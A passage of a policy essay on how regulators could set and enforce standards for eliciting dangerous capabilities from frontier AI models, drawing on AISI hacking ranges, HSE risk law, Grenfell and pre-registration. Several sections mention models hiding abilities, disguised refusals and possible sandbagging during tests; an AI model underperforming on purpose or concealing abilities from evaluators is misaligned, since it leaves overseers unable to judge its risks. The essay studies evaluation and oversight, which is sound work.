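AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a network and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded every time, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

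The result needs some qualification because AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards and a set-up mistake gave them more initial access than intended. Even so, the range can no longer show whether the next OpenAI model is better at hacking than this one, though it can still identify weaker models.

The results for the two versions of Mythos Preview are a good reason to retest, and they support the Frontier Model Forum's caution about testing one checkpoint and assuming that the next will behave the same. The rise from three successes in ten to six could easily be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do. A developer that tested only the earlier version and released the later one would have missed this.

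AISI's shorter hacking tasks have nearly stopped being useful too. AISI kept a 2.5-million-token limit on them to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A developer who copied that limit from a respected government institute could get a badly misleading estimate of danger, because AISI chose it for a different purpose.

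### Why testers have to repeat the work

Even a perfect test would eventually stop being valid. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper limit on the harm particular models could do in a particular setting. The developer finds that limit by having a team of testers stand in for the attackers. The limit holds if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers.

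Redwood gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. But the team can't develop every better scaffold and training method that others will publish over the next two years, and the terrorists will be able to use them. Elicitation can therefore limit the risk only while conditions such as the available scaffolds and training methods stay fixed.

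Redwood proposes dividing a changing situation into short periods and treating each as fixed. The developer tests the model under conditions at least as dangerous as today's, then tests it again when methods improve. The contractors can read the same new research as the attackers, so they keep pace. An unchanged model also becomes more dangerous as tokens get cheaper, because a budget that only a government could afford may come within reach of a small criminal group.

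Retesting works only if the developer can act on the results. If the model is still on the company's own servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model when a retest goes badly. Once somebody has published or stolen the weights, the developer can use a retest only to measure how dangerous the model has become. For a model with public weights, the safety margin in the original test has to cover all later improvements.

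### Which advice lasts

| Advice | What has happened to it | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Named benchmarks | Vals AI retired GPQA Diamond and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified within 17 months of the Forum's report. | No |
| Token budgets | METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. AISI's hacking agents were still improving at 100 times that. | No |
| Prompting tricks | Asking a model to reason step by step matters less now that developers train models to do it anyway. | No |
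| Held-out data | Leaked answers helped to ruin SWE-bench Verified, which makes the advice more important. | Yes, but testers must replace the items |
| Records of settings and attempts | A score means little without the budget behind it. | Yes |
| Failure analysis | Reading transcripts exposed disguised refusals in 2026, as it would have in 2024. | Yes, with better tools |
| Retesting | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished a network that had defeated the earlier one. | Yes |

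The advice that lasts is mostly about how to run an experiment, and scientists in other fields would recognise nearly all of it. The published documents also tend to agree on it. The advice that goes out of date determines how hard testers try to draw out a model's capabilities. It changes faster than the rest of the guidance, even though it is what an inspector would most like to fix in advance.

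METR's guidelines, AISI's protocol, the Frontier Model Forum's report and NIST's AI 800-1 are all more than a year old. Their main principles still hold, but their specific settings have become outdated or were never given, so they pass the stability test only in part. METR's rules for sorting failures have held up particularly well, though METR has not revised the document since 2024. AI 800-2, the International Network's *Best Practice* and NIST's draft on uplift studies are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their stability. *Best Practice* at least avoids naming benchmarks or budgets that would date it.

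### Does change disqualify the guidance?

HSE expects good practice to change, so the need for revision does not by itself disqualify elicitation guidance. But an old elicitation method gets worse as models improve, whereas an old machine guard still protects fingers as well as it did before someone invented a better one. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so the gap between a model's score at a fixed computing budget and what it can really do may widen with each release. If so, a developer that repeated its 2024 tests unchanged would understate its models' capabilities by more each year, even though its records would look consistent.

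HSE's approach therefore suits the lasting advice much better than the settings. A regulator could recognise rules on held-out data, records and failure analysis now and revise them every few years. For budgets, it could recognise a rule instead of a number. The rule would be to test at several budgets, report the curve to the regulator, and treat the highest score as a lower limit if the curve is still rising. AISI is working on something similar, called "minimum informative budgets", by checking whether models keep solving harder tasks as the budget grows. It has not yet published figures, and any it publishes will need frequent revision.

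Numbers such as token budgets are better put in ordinary guidance than in an Approved Code of Practice, because a regulator can change guidance much faster. A token budget in a Code could easily be obsolete before HSE had finished consulting on it.

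## Could guidance shaped by developers fix a low standard of testing?

Guidance shaped by developers could entrench a low standard of testing, even if every developer acted in good faith. If the leading developers publish an honest account of how they test their models, a regulator with few specialists may find it sensible and recognise it as good practice. A developer that follows the account would then have a strong claim to have met its legal duty, and the testing described there would become the minimum that the regulator accepts as lawful.

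Developers have little reason to exceed the minimum standard. Extra elicitation takes time and money, and when it works it makes the model look more dangerous, which may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. A rival that only meets the minimum avoids all of this. Whoever revises the guidance will ask developers what they do, and most will be following the last edition.

Some developers would still do more than a low standard required, because they want to know what they have built or because they fear a lawsuit if somebody misuses it. But they have a commercial reason to bring out the skills customers want, such as programming, rather than dangerous ones.

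### A token budget that stands still

Suppose a regulator recognises guidance that tells developers to test hacking ability with 10 million tokens per attempt. At the time, this costs $10, which is as much as a typical criminal group will spend. Tokens then become ten times cheaper every year, so a group that keeps spending $10 gets ten times as many each year. The model succeeds on 20% of tasks with 10 million tokens, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 15 percentage points. The developer has promised to add safeguards if the model's success rate reaches 40%.

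| Years since recognition | Tokens in the required test | Tokens an attacker gets for $10 | Score in the required test | Attacker's success rate | Cost of a required attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10 million | 20% | 20% | $10 |
| 1 | 10 million | 100 million | 20% | 35% | $1 |
| 2 | 10 million | 1 billion | 20% | 50% | 10 cents |
| 3 | 10 million | 10 billion | 20% | 65% | 1 cent |

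By the second year the attackers are well past 40%, but the developer, who has followed the guidance exactly and hidden nothing, still measures 20% in its test.

These numbers are invented, and real budgets may grow more slowly. Extra tokens also stop helping at some point on many tasks. A developer would probably release new models in the meantime, and those would score above 20% on the old test, so the frozen budget might only delay the warning. But a late warning helps little if the developer has already published the model's weights.

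Guidance that required developers to spend $10 per attempt, instead of 10 million tokens, would have kept pace with these attackers without ever costing developers more than it did at the start. Small drafting choices like this can have large effects, so it is useful to know who makes them.

### Who pays for the guidance and who writes it

The Frontier Model Forum has the closest ties to developers. An undated copy of its *Membership* page lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund the organisation, their representatives make up its board, and it does not lobby. The Forum based its series of briefs on interviews and workshops with members' safety experts, and sought comments from outside researchers "where possible". Its longer report on capability assessments also refers mainly to members' practices.

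The Frontier Model Forum introduced its technical reports as a way to inform people about current practice and support efforts to develop standards. It argued that similar practices across companies would set clear expectations and make their safety claims easier to compare. These are good reasons, but the plan starts by describing current practice, which is also how a low standard of testing could start to become fixed.

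However, the Forum has funded harder tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says that it allocated more than $10 million through the AI Safety Fund, partly for new tests such as the Virology Capability Test. This appears to be the SecureBio test on which OpenAI's o3 outscored its predecessor after an easier version had shown no difference between them.

NIST is a government agency, but developers have influenced its work too. NIST says the practices in its benchmark draft reflect its AI centre's experience of testing models with "leading U.S. AI organizations", as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. It invited comments from everyone but does not plan to publish them. Outsiders will struggle to tell which changes developers asked for, and which of those NIST made, unless somebody obtains the comments through disclosure rules.

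The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on developers for access to their models, but much less for money. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. OpenAI has pledged about £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project and Microsoft has added more, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). A UK government press release lists up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon's cloud business. The project pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and nothing links these contributions to the institute's elicitation protocol.

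The weakness of AISI's position became clear in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute did test OpenAI's Astra model that month. The White House then reportedly asked both companies to hold back newer models until US officials had examined them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

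In October the British government said the institute would keep its early access. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of testing the latest models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last. The institute therefore depends on Washington as well as the companies.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its funders include charitable foundations, individual donors and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses "significant free tokens". In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access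 as an example. At the time, METR still accepted some donations from individual employees of AI companies.

The evidence of influence therefore differs greatly between the documents. Developers supplied most of the content of the Forum's reports and contributed experience to NIST's benchmark draft. The International Network's guidance builds on that draft, so it may have inherited some of the same assumptions. The evidence on METR and AISI shows only that they depend on developers for something valuable. They could be softening their advice to protect their access, but nobody appears to have documented a case. AISI has published results that developers might have preferred to keep private, and METR counts refusals as successes, which can only raise a model's score.

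An independent writer who wants to be practical can also set a low standard of testing. METR, for instance, based the cost of its example protocol partly on what developers could bear.

### What research on industry influence has found

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry comes to dominate the bodies meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions, and elicitation widens the gap in knowledge because a developer can see results that it never reports.

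For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and nine mentioned control over information. The interviews record what these experts worry about, so they cannot establish how often companies succeed. Control over information is the most relevant to elicitation, because a developer that decides which test settings to describe also influences what a regulator thinks is possible.

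Better evidence that companies change rules comes from outside AI. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. Businesses may have written more useful comments, which would make some of this influence deserved. Researchers who wanted to compare NIST's benchmark guidance with the comments on it in the same way would first have to obtain those comments.

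*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) also warns that these government bodies' voluntary relationships with companies may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. It suggests that the institutes be open about their work and leave regulation to other agencies. A separate regulator could then recognise or reject AISI's protocol without risking its own access to models. But the paper also says that keeping technical experts and regulators together would make rules technically sounder.

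*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry participation significantly shaped the EU's Code of Practice and that providers keep considerable discretion over how they comply. Yet independent experts led the drafting, and the Code calls for more elicitation than any of the other documents. Industry participation therefore does not always produce a low standard, though discretion over compliance could still weaken a demanding code.

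### Radios on tugs

Courts dealt with low industry standards long before AI. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held a tug owner responsible for not supplying its tugs with radios, even though Judge Learned Hand found that only one company in the trade supplied them. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide in the end what care the law requires.

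An AI developer therefore could not expect a court to accept its testing merely because its rivals tested the same way. The case is American and not binding in Britain, but HSE takes the same view of common practice.

The comparison fails in some important ways. Radios were cheap and their value at sea was obvious, whereas testers often do not know whether another month of elicitation will reveal anything. The court also ruled after the barges had sunk, while an AI regulator would need to act before the harm, perhaps without knowing that a better method existed. Hand could point to a company that did better, but a regulator would find this difficult using developers' published reports, which Reed and colleagues found give too little detail on elicitation.

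### Cladding on towers

The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in June 2017, after flames spread through the building's combustible cladding. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found that the government's fire safety guidance was defective and that many people in the construction industry treated it as a definitive statement of what the law required.

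One defect was a classification called Class 0, which builders used to judge external panels. It was based on how a panel's surface reacted to fire, so it could not show how a combustible core would burn. In 2001 a test for the government found that panels with the same type of core as Grenfell Tower's burned violently. The government did not publish the result or tighten the guidance, and Class 0 was still in use when the owners refurbished the tower.

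The inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. They manipulated tests and misled their customers. The inquiry criticised the Building Research Establishment, which tested products for manufacturers and advised the government, for failing to protect its independence and scientific rigour. Certification bodies had similar conflicts of interest because they relied on fees from the companies whose products they assessed.

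Grenfell is strong evidence that a weak test can survive in official guidance for years after someone has shown it is weak. It is weaker evidence that companies write bad guidance, because the government issued the guidance and the inquiry blamed ministers' enthusiasm for deregulation as well as the industry. Most of the industry misconduct the inquiry described concerned the tests and certificates that builders relied on. There is no comparable finding of dishonesty against AI developers, and an AI regulator can order a new test much more cheaply than a landlord can replace cladding.

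Class 0 gave builders a simple rating that did not measure what mattered. The clearest parallel is a developer that uses an easy benchmark to declare a dangerous model safe.

### Why developers should still be involved

Developers know things about elicitation that nobody else does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that internal teams have deep knowledge of their own systems and argues that outside assessments can complement their work but not replace it. OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 supports this, since the company itself traced its model's low scores to two settings. If regulators excluded developers, their guidance would probably miss improvements of this kind.

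A written minimum also helps with the developers that test least. Suppose four developers spend two, four, ten and 20 days eliciting dangerous abilities, and a regulator sets a minimum of eight. The first two would have to do more, and in the worst case the other two would cut their work to eight days. The total would fall from 36 days to 32, but the least-tested model would get eight days instead of two. This may well be an improvement if attackers can choose among four similar models, but probably not if the developer that used to spend 20 days has by far the most capable model.

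A vague duty might produce even less testing. A developer that must do "adequate" elicitation can argue that almost any effort was adequate, and a regulator with a small staff may decide not to dispute this. This objection is weaker in Britain, where a company must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Even there, an inspector would have an easier job if they could point to a specific missing step.

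Keeping developers away from the drafting would not remove all undue influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that regulatory capture need not involve corruption and is far from the only problem with a central regulator. It adds that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their own advantage. The largest AI developers might prefer a minimum standard that is too high if smaller rivals could not afford to meet it. A regulator should therefore ask whether a requirement helps testers find dangerous abilities, rather than assume that anything the industry dislikes is good for safety.

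On balance, developers should supply evidence and comment on drafts, because the guidance would be worse without their input, but that does not justify letting them choose the minimum standard of testing.

### How far HSE's own safeguards go

As written, HSE's rules address much of this problem. A company must show that the good practice it follows is up to date, and for high hazards it may have to do more. So the developer in the token example could not simply cite the old 10-million-token budget.

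However, the rules work only if HSE finds out that practice has fallen behind. In a factory, inspectors can see a missing guard, and an injury will draw attention to a bad one. Under-elicitation gives no such signs, because a score of 20% looks the same whether the testing budget was too small or the model cannot do better. By the time an attacker shows that the model can do more, the harm may already be serious.

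HSE challenges companies that lag behind their competitors. This approach would help an AI regulator only if it knew how much testing each developer did, and it would achieve little if they all tested to the same low standard. The regulator would need its own evidence about what better testing finds.

### Who should write the floor

One remedy is to have government scientists and academics who do not work for developers write the guidance, while developers give evidence and comment publicly. The Grenfell inquiry similarly recommended that the bodies advising on building guidance include academics as well as people from industry, and that their members not be drawn only from people who had served on such bodies before. An AI regulator should also publish the comments it receives and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, withholding only details that would help an attacker.

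The main difficulty is finding enough independent experts. The best elicitation teams work for developers, and outsiders need access to the newest models to keep their skills current. A drafting committee without that access might write guidance that is cautious and sensible but suited to year-old models.

However, OpenAI has said that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

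Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that can reject its rules. The AI companies had first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

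Without that oversight, the companies would both set the minimum standard and approve the people who check whether they have met it. This could still be better than no standard, especially if it forced careless developers to test more. A British regulator could use the results as evidence, but would be unwise to recognise the standard without testing it independently. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) also opposes a regulator under White House control, but argues that the companies need independent standard-setting and auditing.

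### Giving the numbers an expiry date

A regulator could make every specific setting, such as a token budget, expire after, say, six months unless renewed. This would keep a setting from staying in force only because nobody had found time to revise it. Independent organisations can neglect their guidance too, as METR has not revised its own guidelines since 2024.

The effect of expiry matters more than its date. If the minimum lapsed, developers would have none to meet until the regulator acted. Making the requirement stricter automatically would be safer. For instance, the required token budget could double every six months until the regulator set a new one.

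In the invented example, this rule would raise the budget from 10 million tokens to 320 million after two and a half years. The model would then score about 43% in the required test, which would trigger the safeguards. This would be late, because the attackers would pass 40% during the second year, but the fixed budget would never have triggered them. Developers would also have a reason to help the regulator choose a sensible figure, since delay would raise their costs. The rule might eventually require wasteful testing on tasks where extra tokens don't improve results, so a developer should be able to stop early if it can show that the results have levelled off.

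### Letting outsiders test again

Outside testers could check whether the floor is still high enough by working on the same models with better methods. To do this they need more than the access an ordinary customer gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
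|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": testers also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | "White-box": testers can examine the model's internal workings fully and fine-tune it. | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

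Deeper access should help testers miss fewer dangerous abilities. It also helps them avoid false alarms, because they can repeat tests and understand the results better. Fine-tuning is especially important, since in some experiments it recovered hidden abilities that prompting could not. Under this scheme, only AL3 clearly provides fine-tuning access. AL1 testers can still do useful work if the developer gives them a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

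Testing time also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo, another testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is far short of the EU Code's 20 business days. A team might find less in four days with full access than in a month with ordinary access.

Giving testers more access creates security risks. A tester could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and somebody might steal the weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, records of what testers do, and secure rooms for sensitive documents. These precautions take staff time, so a regulator might reserve AL3 for the most capable models.

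The three levels also show how current practice could lead regulators to set too low a standard. Charnock and colleagues based the levels partly on what companies currently provide, and they match AL1 to the "best practice" mentioned in the EU Code. A regulator that required only best practice could therefore require just black-box access with minimal information, largely because developers already provide that. Although this reflects current practice fairly, it would be a poor minimum requirement for testing models that may be hiding abilities.

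The regulator should randomly select some of the models it retests. The Forum suggests that targeted checks may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. But an under-elicited model looks further from the threshold than it is, so poor testing by a developer could spare the model closer inspection. Random selection would catch some of these cases without requiring the regulator to retest every release.

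### Setting the floor by results

A regulator could also judge the outcome of elicitation instead of prescribing the steps. For example, it might require developers to report a score that a competent outside team, given two weeks and suitable access, cannot raise by more than five percentage points. This resembles METR's test of whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result, except that an outside team would actually make the attempt, and the developer would face consequences if the score rose by more than the limit.

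Suppose the developer reports 30% and the outside team reaches 38%. The developer would fail by three points, even if it had followed every step in the published guidance. It would then have to repeat its assessment or use the higher score when deciding on safeguards. The check would give developers a reason to do more than their competitors, because better elicitation beforehand would make failure less likely. They could also adopt new methods without waiting for a committee to approve them.

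Small tests would make this comparison unreliable. If each team used a separate set of 100 tasks, the eight-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to five points would take nearly 700 tasks for each team. Giving both teams the same held-out tasks would usually help, provided the developer had not tuned its set-up on them.

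Developers could pass easily if the outside team was weak, so the regulator would have to check the team too, perhaps by giving it a model with a deliberately hidden ability and seeing whether the team could recover it. The rule would also need to require a few steps, such as keeping full logs and removing refusals, because an inspector could not tell from a missed target alone what had gone wrong. But developers would be less likely to do only those steps if they could complete all of them and still fail.

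## How can a regulator judge testing effort without settled good practice?

When good practice is missing or incomplete, a British regulator expects the company to show from first principles that the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says the agency's detailed advice to inspectors is for unusual work with no established good practice, and for work that could cause a disaster, such as running a petrochemical plant. Testing the most advanced AI models arguably fits both descriptions.

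### Arguing from first principles

ONR reduces the argument to two questions: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so? A developer that wanted to stop eliciting a model would have to list what it could still try, such as an inference budget ten times larger, fine-tuning on tasks close to the dangerous one, or a new team of testers, and give a reason for rejecting each.

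ONR wants such lists to begin with the safest option and to include partial measures and combinations. For a developer, the safest option might be something other than a test, such as assuming that its model is dangerous and adding the safeguards straight away, or releasing it only to trusted users while testing continues. If several options are reasonably practicable, HSE expects the company to adopt the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is significantly cheaper.

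HSE's inspectors of hazardous industries treat a risk as low enough once neither they nor the operator can think of another measure that looks reasonable. This approach depends on somebody having good ideas. An experienced refinery inspector knows what other refineries do, but an AI inspector who has never elicited a recent model's capabilities may run out of suggestions long before the developer's staff would, and those staff have little reason to volunteer more.

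### How large a disproportion is "gross"?

A company can support its argument with a cost-benefit analysis, but HSE will not accept the analysis on its own. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also bars companies from using the analysis to justify an intolerable risk or to replace good practice with something weaker.

The disproportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which the company must still pay for a safety measure. The best-known figures come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. HSE's nuclear inspectors took these as their starting point, and its inspectors of other hazardous industries use similar figures.

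These are rules of thumb with no legal force, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the factor. Some lawyers doubt the gross disproportion test itself. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a judgment in *Baker v Quantum* (2011) that called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025 the taskforce reviewing nuclear regulation recommended asking what is proportionate instead. Wangmo reported in September 2026 that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

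### Pricing another month of elicitation

Suppose a developer has finished its planned tests and found nothing alarming. Another month of testing would cost £2 million, which is in the same range as METR's figures for a whole evaluation.

A regulator could use OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk as a starting point for estimating the harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company uses the term when a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of property damage in one incident. HSE's checklist values preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, so 50 deaths come to about £67 million. The figure would be higher in today's prices.

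Finding a dangerous ability prevents harm only if someone would have used it and the developer's response stops them. If finding it cut the chance of an attack that would kill 50 people by ten percentage points, the expected harm avoided would be about £6.7 million.

Let *C* be the cost of the extra month, *p* the chance that it reveals a dangerous ability the earlier tests missed, *H* the expected harm avoided if it does, and *D* the disproportion factor. The developer can refuse the extra month only if:

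*C* > *D* × *p* × *H*

If *p* is 5%, the expected benefit is about £334,000, and the month of testing costs six times that. The testing would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The developer would have to do it under a disproportion factor of ten, but not under a factor of two.

The break-even probability is *C* / (*D* × *H*). With a factor of ten, it is £2 million divided by £67 million, or about 3%. The table shows how it changes with the harm and the factor.

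| Expected harm avoided (*H*) | Break-even probability, factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £670,000 | Never reached | Never reached | 30% |
| £6.7 million | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| £67 million | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

When the harm estimate rises tenfold, the break-even probability falls tenfold, and an error of that size is easy to make. At HSE's values, $1 billion of property damage counts for roughly ten times as much as 50 deaths, so the break-even probability depends heavily on whether the developer uses the deaths or the property damage in OpenAI's definition.

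Testers can use the same formula to decide when to stop. Suppose the chance of finding something is 5% in the first extra month and halves every month after that. With a factor of ten and £6.7 million of harm, only the first month is worth requiring, because the second month's 2.5% chance is below the break-even figure. With £67 million of harm, the developer would have to continue for five months.

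A delayed launch could matter more. HSE lets companies count only the lost production they cannot recover. If the developer permanently loses the £40 million the model would have earned in that month, the cost rises to £42 million and the break-even probability rises from 3% to 63%. If customers pay a month later instead, the developer loses little more than the interest, about £117,000 at HSE's 3.5% discount rate, and the break-even probability stays close to 3%.

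The true figure is probably between the two, since a model loses value as rivals catch up. An inspector should examine this figure closely. HSE would expect the developer to consider fitting the tests around other work before the launch. The developer would also have to deduct any savings from the cost, for example if it found a cheaper way to run its model during elicitation.

### Why the numbers are weak

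HSE's worked example is a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. Engineers can base such estimates partly on how often valves and pumps have failed elsewhere. Even so, HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. AI testers have no comparable record of how often another month of elicitation reveals a dangerous ability.

Under HSE's rule for uncertain figures, if an input could be wrong by a factor of three and the company has not used a cautious value, a cost less than three times the limit is not compelling evidence against a measure. If AI estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, a developer would need a cost more than ten times the limit, or 100 times the benefit, before its refusal was convincing. In the example with £6.7 million of harm, it would have to show that the chance of finding anything was below 0.3%,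 and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish 0.3% from 3%.

Very large harms cause the opposite problem. Suppose finding the ability would also remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that killed a million people. That would prevent another 1,000 expected deaths, valued at about £1.3 billion, and lower the break-even probability to about 0.015%. Under the halving assumption, the developer would then have to test for nine months instead of one, so whoever chooses the worst case can largely determine the required testing time.

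The calculation can still show what the two sides disagree about. An inspector can ask which assumption would have to change for the developer to keep testing, and then examine that assumption. Since HSE favours precaution when uncertainty is large and the possible harm is serious, a regulator should usually require another month of testing when the main argument against it is a guess about *p*.

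### Recognising the settled parts

The published guidance can narrow this argument. The regulator could recognise as good practice the steps on which the documents broadly agree, such as using held-out data, keeping full logs and analysing failures, and leave inference budgets, fine-tuning and the stopping point to be argued from first principles. A developer could not then use a cost-benefit analysis simply to justify skipping a recognised step.

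To check these steps, inspectors could, for example, read the transcripts of 20 randomly chosen failed runs and see whether the developer recorded the right cause of each failure. They could also search the tuning logs for items that appeared in the final test.

However, a developer could pass these checks with very little elicitation. For example, it could try three prompts in a basic scaffold, hold out 50 questions, and keep perfect records. The regulator should therefore state that following the recognised steps makes a result easier to trust but does not show that the testers tried hard enough.

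### Recognising guidance provisionally

A regulator could go further and accept a fuller standard, including specific budgets, for a trial period of perhaps a year. An expiry date would keep outdated settings from staying in force, but the trial should also test whether the standard works. For example, the regulator could ask outside teams to retest six models that developers had assessed under the standard. If those teams raised the score by more than ten points on two or more models, the regulator would tighten or withdraw the standard.

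Six models are too few for a precise judgement, and two bad results could be due to chance. But waiting for a large sample could take years, and the regulator can order more tests after a doubtful result before it punishes anyone.

Inspectors would check that the developer had used the current version of the provisional standard and handed over its results. A developer might still hurry to release a model just before a stricter version took effect, or withhold data that would make the regulator tighten the standard. To discourage this, the regulator could let developers rely on the standard only if they supplied their logs, and could require retests of models still in service when the standard changed. The regulator should not penalize a developer for having followed the earlier version in good faith.

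### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety tests, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Tests of an existing model rest on three main assumptions:

- The testers have considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands for.
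- The testers have adequately elicited the model's abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify the assumption about elicitation when the danger is misuse. The developer can give its testers advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning and a model without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored online service. This argument fails if someone steals the model's weights.

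They see no clear way to justify it for a model that might cause harm on its own. Testers would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and the model might be sandbagging. Tests meant to predict what future models can do need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop.

An inspector could check the factual parts of each justification. If a developer says its testers had more resources than a criminal group, the logs should show their token budget, which model version they used and whether they fine-tuned it. But a developer could copy the list of assumptions from the paper and write that "experienced staff" had done the elicitation. It could also hide a doubtful assumption among 50 trivial ones. Both would be harder if the developer had to say what result would prove each assumption wrong.

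Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They say developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, so the rule could stop much of the work on advanced models. A regulator could instead take the milder step of requiring developers to assume a model has any ability they have failed to rule out.

### Registering the test plan

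*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether evaluators changed their plans after seeing the results. Its protocol has six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators file their plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data, and explain any departures from it in their final report. The plan can stay private, which would suit tests for dangerous abilities.

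Two of the paper's ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, and Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute already uses pre-registration. But they illustrate the pre-registration protocol by applying it to five completed studies and one hypothetical case. Those examples can't show whether registering a plan makes developers test harder.

Registration works well in medicine, where it helps stop drug companies from hiding unfavourable results. A drug company may be tempted to keep analysing its data until the drug seems to work, whereas an AI developer may be tempted to stop testing while its model still seems harmless. A plan for elicitation should therefore set a minimum amount of work and require testers to continue if, for instance, the score is still rising at the largest budget. The plan cannot list every prompt in advance, but it can specify the model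 versions, budgets and stopping rule.

An inspector could check that the plan came before the tests by comparing its date with the dates in the logs. But a dishonest developer might run the tests on a separate system, see the results and then register a plan that fits them. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers can prevent this by requiring changes to the plan, even minor ones. A regulator could add an unexpected task or a larger budget to each plan, since a developer that had already finished testing would not have tried either.

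A developer could still register a weak plan and follow it exactly, so the regulator would need to judge the plan itself, preferably before testing began. That is also the easiest time to ask ONR's two questions, because the developer can add another two weeks of testing without postponing an announced launch.

### Asking for a safety case

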